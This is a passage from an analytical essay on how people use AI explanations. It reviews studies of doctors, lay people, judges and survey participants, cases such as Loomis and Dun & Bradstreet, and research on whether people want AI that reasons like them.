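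But this calculation counts all mistakes equally. Most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and mistaking a mole for melanoma usually does much less harm than missing a cancer. The explanations also did little to help people tell good advice from bad. Participants tended to trust the written ones even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay person could see some asymmetry but couldn't judge whether it mattered.

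The primary care doctors had the harder task of naming a disease from a photograph, with dozens of conditions to consider. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% of the time with it. The bare prediction helped them most and the written explanation least. This is the reverse of the order for lay people, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. But the difference between the bare prediction and the written explanation was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that doctors are better off without explanations.

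Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a "firewall". Lead author Orson Xu says there that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. This account is plausible, but the doctors' unaided accuracy was so low that it had little room to fall.

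A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better support. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students than among the doctors. This measure is imperfect, since someone who doesn't know the diagnosis and ignores the AI would also count as deferential.

The order also mattered for doctors. The share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before giving their own diagnosis than when they answered first. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that people should have to give their own diagnosis before the AI suggests other possibilities. This would help lay people only if they knew enough to form an opinion worth keeping. Their unaided accuracy in the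 experiment was about 70%, after a tutorial.

### Doctors who were right until they saw the AI's sources

A third study from Chanda's group tested doctors who had more to lose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Doctors expect medical claims to rest on published evidence, so citations match a professional norm, whatever an individual doctor's style.

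In the experiment, 46 physicians made 736 decisions. They answered each multiple-choice question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

When a physician was wrong and the assistant was right, the physician switched to the assistant's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. Apparent support helped in these cases, but it was harmful when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians then kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when one did.

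No passage could have proved a wrong answer correct, but Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Physicians who examined the sources, as their training recommends, could therefore still end up worse off.

These last figures come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds. The study also didn't test the assistant without citations, so its results don't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from them. An experiment that paired right and wrong answers with different kinds of citation could settle both points.

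The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-4V wrote the explanations in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Newer models are much more capable and should make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't by itself make people less likely to follow the mistakes that remain. People may even check less often as errors become rarer.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. They argue that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give an AI's advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. They also argue that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They are mainly concerned with text that looks like a record of the model's reasoning but may not be one. Their argument is weaker for explanations that users can check themselves, such as the count of 1,000 people.

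### What clinicians, patients and caregivers ask for

Interviews can show what people want from an explanation, but not whether it would improve their decisions. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. The researchers showed them a tool that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate and lists the factors behind the warning. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations that fit their mental model of the patient. Four valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view, and one senior doctor said a plausible explanation would make them reconsider.

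An AI can match a clinician's form of explanation and still challenge their conclusion. For example, a clinician may want the AI to use familiar concepts, such as falling blood pressure, but also want to hear that the blood pressure suggests a different problem from the one they suspected.

Twelve of the 14 clinicians said agreement with their own thinking made them trust a tool. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and some said they would check a patient after any warning, even a badly explained one. But Rahman and colleagues showed them only correct warnings, so we can't tell from the interviews whether a familiar explanation would have led them to accept a false warning.

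In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians to rate three kinds of explanation for an AI's predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. The clinicians liked a ranked list of factors best because it was simple, but ratings varied with specialty and experience, and even pairs matched for experience seldom gave the same ratings. On average, they agreed with the AI 86% of the time, although half of the predictions they saw were wrong, meaning that they differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. The hospital's decisions may not always have been the best ones, but the clinicians' satisfaction with an explanation was still no sign that they could spot an error.

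Patients and caregivers ask for somewhat different things. Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers about tools that infer a person's mental state from data such as movement, voice and sleep. The table shows how many people in each group raised each point. Interviewers did not necessarily ask about these points, so the counts are not survey results.

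| What would make the output trustworthy | Adolescents | Caregivers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees with their own beliefs and experience | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| It agrees with other sources they trust | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| It shows which data it used | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| It gives clear criteria for its classification | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Clinicians wanted to know, for instance, why a cutoff was 15 and not 20. Several caregivers said they would take the result to a doctor. Adolescents most often compared the result with how they felt, and one was unsure about trusting a tool that labeled them sad when they didn't feel sad.

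Rai and colleagues warn that people who trust an AI because it agrees with them may be showing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Whether that trust is a mistake depends on the subject. An adolescent has good evidence about whether she is sad, so her disagreement is a reason to doubt the tool, but she has much weaker evidence about whether a mole is cancerous. Even her feelings may not be independent of the tool, since one adolescent said that if they began to feel the way the tool described, they would latch onto the idea.

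This is another reason for an AI to ask for the user's view before giving its own. An AI that asked a patient Kleinman's questions about what she thinks is wrong and what she fears most would learn which explanation she needs. It would also record what she thought before a fluent answer could influence her, so she and her doctor could later see what had changed her mind.

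## Court cases, legal rules and studies on judges and defendants

A judge and a defendant may want different things from a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, whereas a doctor and a patient usually both want a correct diagnosis. The judge has to decide the case and justify the decision. The defendant needs to be able to show that the prediction is wrong, or that the court gave it too much weight. An explanation that is good enough for the judge may therefore be useless to the defendant.

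### The score in the Loomis case

The best-known example is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS compares an offender's history with data on a larger group and scores three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

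The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. He gave Loomis consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his past, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He couldn't see how COMPAS weighed the answers, because Northpointe treated this as a trade secret. So he could have challenged the number of arrests, but not the weight the program gave them. An expert for the defence testified that the court didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

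The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the report, and that Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must include a warning that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that some studies suggest the scores overrate the risk from minority offenders, and that nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

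Loomis and the judge received the same explanation, but neither could learn much from it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that her court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. This helped persuade the higher court that he had used them properly, but nobody could check his claim about his own reasoning.

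### Intuition and risk scores on the bench

In a 2001 study, one of a series on judges' reasoning, law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich asked 167 federal magistrate judges to decide hypothetical cases. In one case, the judges estimated damages for a man badly injured by a truck with faulty brakes. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request had no merit, because the injuries were obviously worth far more. But judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among those who hadn't seen it. This is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just considered. A risk score might affect a judge in the same way, even if the judge sincerely believes it made no difference.

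In another question, similar to the screening test, the judges had to estimate how likely it was that a worker had been negligent, given that a barrel had come loose and injured someone. Because negligence was very rare, the right answer was about 8%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range from four options, and about as many chose the highest range. They did better than the gynaecologists, but many judges could still misread a risk score in the same way.

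In 2007 the same researchers reported that 252 Florida trial judges had averaged 1.23 correct answers on a test of three questions, each with a wrong answer that seems obviously right. They concluded that judges mostly decide by intuition but sometimes override it by deliberating. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent work showing that the order of the evidence also influences judges and other legal professionals.

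Experiments with invented cases can't show what judges do with real scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined what happened when Virginia courts adopted risk scores for sentencing. An earlier version of the paper reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Overall, there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

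Part of the reason was that the judges and the program treated age differently. Young people reoffend more often, so the program counted youth as a risk. Judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who departs from the score for this reason isn't making a mistake about probability. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin similarly noted that sentences also serve to punish and deter, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't address.

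Judges may also use a recommendation to protect themselves from criticism. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for judges, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, judges' satisfaction with an AI's explanation may partly reflect how well the explanation would shield them from criticism.

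### Whether an AI should copy judges

Developers who want an AI to reason like a judge have to choose whether it should match how judges decide cases or how they explain their decisions. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked federal judges to decide an appeal in an invented war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and legal policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

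In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to the language model GPT-4o. It followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done in the same experiment. They tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

In a 2026 follow-up, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. They showed at best weak signs of following the law, and sympathy had no detectable effect on them in this experiment. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while GPT-5 applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

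These experiments can show how decisions change when one detail changes, but not which decisions are best. Each used a single case and a few dozen judges. Posner doesn't conclude that AI should replace judges, and asks whether anyone would want law students on the bench. Judges' sympathy may reflect experience that formal rules leave out. Posner also points out that AI systems learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, and that this story may differ from how judges actually decide.

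But judges' departures from the law probably aren't all wise, since their answers in the car accident case varied without any sign of mercy. Some departures are also unjust. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Kentucky tool meant to help more people get bail. Judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew.

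An AI trained to predict judges' decisions would learn leniency towards the young, sympathy for likeable defendants and harshness towards Black defendants, without learning which of these to keep. A better guide is whether judges are willing to state the reason publicly. If a judge writes that a defendant is only 19 and therefore less to blame, the prosecutor can dispute this on appeal, which is impossible when the judge leaves the reason out. By this test, the AI should follow the legal profession's norms rather than its members' habits. If mercy is appropriate in sentencing, an AI that assists judges should openly list the facts that support it and leave the judge to weigh them.

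### What defendants and lay people judge to be fair

People who lose a case don't always feel cheated. In 1984 the psychologist Tom Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and about half of them again a year later. Whether people saw the authorities as legitimate depended more on whether they thought the procedure had been fair than on whether they had won. Tyler identifies several things that make a procedure seem fair: a chance to tell one's side, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment, and signs that the authorities care about doing right. An explanation can help with these if it responds to what the person said. Interviews can't prove that fair treatment caused these attitudes, since people who already trust the courts may also remember their treatment more favourably.

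More recent experiments replace the human judge with a program. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. People thought the human was fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision they could understand. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested 267 people with an invented loan application. Participants thought the lender had informed the applicant more fairly when it explained the decision, and they rated the procedure as fairer when the applicant could contest the decision. Adding a human overseer had no detectable effect.

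Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) tested four ways of explaining automated decisions, such as listing how much each factor counted or describing a similar past case. When participants saw only one kind of explanation, the kind made little difference to how just they thought the decision was. When they saw several, they tended to like the past case least. Lawyers often argue from past cases, so this kind of explanation may seem natural to a judge but arbitrary to the person affected.

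Participants in these experiments imagined a decision and had nothing to lose. The experiments also measured whether a decision seemed fair, and people can misjudge fairness. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did. A court could therefore make defendants feel heard by letting them speak, even if it ignored what they said.

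### When ordinary people set the standard

Many legal questions depend on ordinary people's judgment rather than an expert's. For example, a shop is liable for a customer's fall if it didn't take the care a reasonable person would have taken, and in many American cases a jury decides how much care that is. In earlier research by Kevin Tobia, people's idea of a reasonable amount, such as a reasonable delay in a building project, fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

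In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 language models what amounts would be reasonable in 25 legally significant situations. They asked about half of 500 people the same questions, and asked the rest for the ideal amounts. The models' answers were mostly in the same range as people's, but some differed considerably.

| Reasonable amount | Median answer from people | Median answer from models |
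|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Time an employer can bar a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

In all five cases, the models' answers were more favourable to the government or a company than people's answers were. They were also much more alike. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied. On average, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants.

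Some of the models' answers may be legal rules they had learned. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and 24 hours is a common notice period for landlords. Such answers would help someone who asks what the law allows, but not someone who wants to know what ordinary people consider reasonable. The participants were paid volunteers who answered alone, while jurors hear evidence and discuss it.

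Lay people collectively set the standard of reasonableness, but individual users don't set it for their own cases. A driver who thinks it reasonable to text at traffic lights doesn't set the standard for drivers. An AI should estimate what the community would think and report how much people disagree. If similar models gave every user the same estimate, people might start to treat it as a rule. Judges have begun to consult these systems too. One federal appellate judge asked an AI whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the idea that language models can provide objective evidence of how ordinary people understand legal texts.

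### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives some people a right that Loomis did not have. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to an Austrian court, this information suggested that her credit was very good, even though the actual profiling had led to the refusal.

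The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The customer had to be able to understand which of her data led to the result and how, so that she could contest it. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that it would have approved the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

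The judgment therefore supports adapting the form of an explanation to the person affected, but requires its content to be faithful. The GDPR also requires particularly clear language in information for a child. If the score the customer received really differed from the one that counted against her, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

The CJEU also treated trade secrets differently from the court in Wisconsin. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't rule out disclosing trade secrets in advance.

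This right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but an automated score can itself count as the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling, a score counts if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer. The GDPR doesn't govern criminal prosecutions, so a European defendant in Loomis's position couldn't rely on the judgment directly.

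Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions but requires less detail. It concerns decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice. These systems include credit scoring, tools that help the police assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that help courts interpret facts and law. People who are seriously affected by such a decision, and who think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and it doesn't specify how clear the explanation must be for a particular person.

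Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. But the EU's later "digital omnibus" package postpones the main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027. It also postpones the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is uncertain how much use anyone can make of Article 86 before then.

### One record of reasons in two wordings

Abrahamson thought a judge who considers a risk score should have to record an assessment of its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. The defendant, the prosecution, the public and a higher court could then examine the same reasoning. An AI could word that record differently for the judge and the defendant. The table shows how this might work for an invented risk program, under limits like Wisconsin's.

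| In the record | Wording for the judge | Wording for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 8 out of 10 | Eighth decile of the comparison group | At least 70 of every 100 people in the comparison group scored lower than you |
| Effect of 12 earlier arrests | Prior arrests: +2 points | Without these arrests, your score would be 6. Check that all 12 are yours |
| No local test of accuracy | No validation study for this state | Nobody has checked how accurate the program is for people in this state |
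| Limits on use | May not determine imprisonment or sentence length | The judge may not send you to prison because of this score. If you think this happened, ask your lawyer about an appeal |

The defendant's version gives the same reasons as the judge's but adds advice on what to check and how to object, which is what the defendant needs the explanation for. Both parties should be able to read both versions, so that a defence lawyer can see whether the plain wording has left out something important. Sharing both versions also applies the publicity test, since a court that would be embarrassed to show the defendant the judge's version is probably hiding something.

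A shared record can mislead if the reasons in it are incomplete. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote reasons that left out what seems to have influenced them, and a language model can do the same. If an AI accurately translated those reasons for a defendant, the account would be clearer but still misleading. An outside expert can test a risk program by changing one input at a time and checking whether the score changes as the record describes, but nobody can test a judge this way in a single case. The record should therefore separate what the program calculated from what the judge says about using it.

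Another objection is that a kind, clear explanation may persuade a defendant not to bring an appeal that would have succeeded, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the AI might begin by saying that the judge considered everything carefully and mention the missing accuracy test only at the end. Tyler's findings make this a serious worry, because people who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept its result, which may be wrong.

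People with relevant training can still be reassured by a misleading explanation. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a program for bail decisions that used race and gender, then described it with rules that made similar predictions without using either. People familiar with bail decisions trusted the program more after reading those rules than after reading an explanation that mentioned race and gender.

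Giving the defendant only the judge's technical version wouldn't solve this, since someone who can't understand an explanation can't find the error in it. Courts should judge the wording by whether it helps people appeal when they have grounds to, not by whether they feel satisfied. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers an invented defendant's file, with another person's arrest added to half of the copies. A good explanation would increase challenges to the copies with the error but not to the accurate ones. If a gentler wording reduced challenges to both, it would be making people more compliant without helping them understand the decision.

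## Surveys on whether people want an AI that reasons as they do

A defendant's satisfaction is a poor test of a court's explanation. People's wishes matter more when they choose an AI to advise them or act for them, because they can refuse to use one whose reasoning they dislike. A few researchers have asked people directly whether they want an AI that reasons as they do. The answers depend on how the researchers describe the alternatives and how much the AI would be allowed to do.

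### Three AIs with the same accuracy

Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had put this question to users, so they ran a pilot survey. They recruited 150 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and excluded eight who had answered unusually fast or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI:

- Process-Hidden AI cannot give an accurate account of how it reached its output.
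- Machine-Reasoning AI accurately reports its reasoning, but this "can feel unfamiliar or foreign" and is very different from the participant's own.
- Human-Reasoning AI accurately reports its reasoning, which mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

The survey asked participants whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the Human-Reasoning AI if all three AIs were equally accurate, and 86.6% said yes. This question is easy to say yes to, since even someone who would want such an AI only once could do so.

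Participants then said which AI they would prefer for each of 16 tasks, or that they had no preference. A statistically significant majority chose the Human-Reasoning AI for five tasks, including advice on a moral dilemma, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail decisions and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the Machine-Reasoning AI for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. They were least likely to care which AI predicted the weather or scheduled meetings. So people mostly wanted human reasoning for questions about what ought to happen, and cared less about it when events would show whether the answer was right.

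The survey's wording limits what these results show. The Human-Reasoning AI copies a thoughtful, informed person, who may reason quite differently from the participant. Someone who knows they are impulsive with money could choose it because it would not reason as they do. That answer would support a shared standard of good human reasoning at least as well as it supports matching each user. The survey also described the Machine-Reasoning AI as one that could feel foreign, which makes it less appealing as an adviser on a moral dilemma. It might have received more support if the survey had described its method as "different from yours but easy to follow".

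Some participants seem to have chosen the Human-Reasoning AI because it explains itself. Asked when they would want it, one wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion." The Machine-Reasoning AI would also have explained its process. The bail question concerned the participant's own eligibility, so it measured how people would like an AI to judge them, not whether judges think an AI should reason as they do.

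Later questions did refer to the participant's own reasoning. Participants imagined buying a self-driving car that might have to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable crash, and running a hospital that used an AI to allocate kidneys when it was short-staffed. Most considered accuracy essential. Over a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would "with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter rated this very desirable. More than half rated each of these features essential or very desirable: truthful explanations, explanations they could easily understand, the ability to adjust the AI's reasoning, and having the AI correct errors they would be prone to.

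Participants then ranked six AIs for the same two scenarios. Their first choice reasoned as they would want to, was easy to understand and let them modify its reasoning. They ranked the same AI without the option to modify it second, and one that reasoned very differently but was easy to understand and modifiable third. Participants were therefore willing to give up some control for familiar reasoning, even when the unfamiliar reasoning was clear. This is the survey's best evidence that people value similarity for its own sake.

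But participants did not value similar reasoning above all other qualities. Keswani and colleagues also asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI when the stakes were low and when they were high. High stakes raised the average rating of a clear explanation by 0.80 points, of correcting the user's errors by 0.76, and of accuracy by 0.65. They raised the rating of deciding as the participant would by 0.37, the smallest increase of the five.

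### Advisors that share a person's reasons

In this survey, an AI that reasoned like the participant would also have reached similar decisions. Park and colleagues separated similar reasoning from similar decisions in an experiment with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values, such as how much they cared about success or the people close to them. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, including the one about Maya's birthday party.

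For each dilemma, the researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option the participant's values favoured. Three AI advisors replied, and participants chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own.

| Advisor matches | Recommends the option the participant's values favour | Argues from the value the participant ranks higher | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
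| Decision and reasons | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Decision only | Yes | No | 29% |
| Reasons only | No | Yes | 40% |

In Maya's case, the advisor that matched only people's reasons told those who put friends first to stay at home for the sake of the friendship. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like hearing an alternative that starts from what they care about, as they might from a devil's advocate who shares their values.

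But the percentages may have a simpler explanation. Two of the three advisors always recommended the same option. If participants ignored the reasons and preferred the other option 40% of the time, the remaining 60% of choices would split between these two advisors at about 30% each, very close to the observed 31% and 29%. Comparing these two advisors is the fairest test of whether reasons matter, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Participants may not have noticed that the reasons differed. In a pretest, readers could usually name the value behind a single reply, but when they compared two replies with the same recommendation, they rated the difference in reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

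The researchers also inferred what participants wanted to do from the questionnaire, so the advisor that matched only their reasons may not have contradicted what they actually wanted. About 88% of participants ranked care for others above success and power, and the preference for this advisor was stronger in dilemmas that set those values against each other. In these dilemmas, it usually gave a caring person a caring reason to choose the more ambitious option, which some participants may have welcomed as permission to do so.

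People's sense that an advisor matched them was also a poor guide to which one did. Of the 95 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, 31 said that their favourite advisor fitted their own thinking or values. Nine of them had chosen the advisor that matched both their decision and their reasons, 12 the one that matched only their decision, and 10 the one that matched only their reasons.

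*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports that people responded better to an AI's moral verdicts when these fitted their own beliefs. However, those verdicts were about other people's behaviour, and someone choosing whom to ask about their own dilemma may want a second view.

### From asking to delegating

Park and colleagues then gave participants new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, choosing which job applicants should advance, and dividing $1,000 among charities. Participants decided, without seeing what the advisors would do, which advisor, if any, they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also said whether they would let an advisor draft replies to friends who had asked for advice.

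Participants no longer preferred the advisor that matched only the reasons. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the advisor that matched both, although no advisor had a statistically significant lead. This makes sense if people can enjoy an unexpected argument as long as they make the decision themselves, but the tasks had also changed, and participants now had to rely on their memory of the advisors or a short recap.

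Participants also refused all three advisors more often when the advisor had a larger role: in 12% of cases when consulting, 27% when drafting and 38% when the advisor would act on its own. The questions about consulting and acting used the same six tasks, so most of the difference between 12% and 38% probably comes from what the AI would be allowed to do. Every participant could have chosen an advisor that had consistently matched both their measured values and the decisions those values favoured, so matching alone did not persuade people to delegate.

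People with clear priorities were especially reluctant to let an advisor write for them, even though their wishes should be the easiest for an AI to work out. Park and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how far apart they had rated the competing values. The group with the widest gaps refused to let any advisor draft a reply 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the group with the narrowest.

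### Triage and the limits of tolerance

The US military has a practical reason to study delegation. After an attack or accident, medics may have more casualties than they can treat and must decide whom to help first (triage). Experts often disagree about these decisions, and many have no right answer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment to develop algorithms that share important attributes with trusted humans, such as their way of assessing a situation and their principles for prioritising care (DARPA, 2023).

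Researchers have to measure an attribute before they can match it. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage scenarios in which each option reflects a high or low level of some attribute. For example, a highly risk-averse person may accept a somewhat worse average result in return for a smaller gap between the best and worst outcomes. Researchers can then test whether an AI picks the options that such a person would pick.

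McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The researchers measured how much each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with current ones. Participants then rated their trust in AIs whose decisions were close to or far from their own. Closer decisions predicted more trust, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When staff who were willing to delegate had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unmatched one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Similarity can have a weak influence on trust and still decide most choices if the two AIs differ in little else.

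Civilians responded similarly. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 people with no medical training. When the AI's decision matched the participant's, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. Explanations most affected people who already agreed with the AI, so they seemed to reinforce trust more than create it. Amy Summerville and colleagues studied both online volunteers and military triage experts in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). According to Keswani and colleagues, both groups were more willing to trust and delegate to an AI that they thought made medical decisions as they would.

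McVay's and Smith's teams measured whether the AI made the same decisions as the medic, which it could do without reasoning like the medic. The extra trust may come from medics seeing the AI as competent rather than from wanting it to be similar to them, since they presumably think their own decisions are good.

In a 2025 study by Joseph Borders and others, described by Keswani and colleagues, medics said they would hand triage decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal danger than they did, as long as the risk stayed within a range the profession considers acceptable. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to colleagues who put their own group first. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI may need to treat some of a user's standards as flexible and others as absolute.

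This weakens the case for building a separate AI for every medic. If medics accept one another's attitudes to danger, a single moderately cautious system might suit most of them, provided it never used reasons they reject outright. Such a system would follow the profession's norms more than each medic's own style.

### The reasoning people have and the reasoning they endorse

An AI that reasons as its user does could copy how the user actually decides or how the user thinks they should. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says she values applicants from varied educational backgrounds, but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. An AI trained on her past choices would learn to favour those graduates too, while one that followed her stated principle would often disagree with her.

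Machine learning researchers have usually trusted people's choices over their statements. Keswani and colleagues think people will delegate only to an AI that follows reasoning they endorse. They therefore suggest that when a manager's choices conflict with her stated reasoning, the system should show her the conflict in private and ask whether to correct the model or her decision. Their survey was also about endorsed reasoning, since it asked about an AI that decides as participants would with enough time and information.

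Her statement may not be a better guide than her choices. She may say she values variety because saying so sounds good, or her choices may reflect something useful she has noticed about certain applicants but can't put into words. A system could test this by showing her pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their university. If she keeps choosing the elite graduate and is dismayed to learn of the pattern, she will probably want the AI to avoid it. If she defends her choices, her stated principle was incomplete. Goodman described a similar process, in which people adjust their rules and judgments to fit each other. But Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know at first how they want to decide, and that there is little evidence on the best way to resolve such conflicts.

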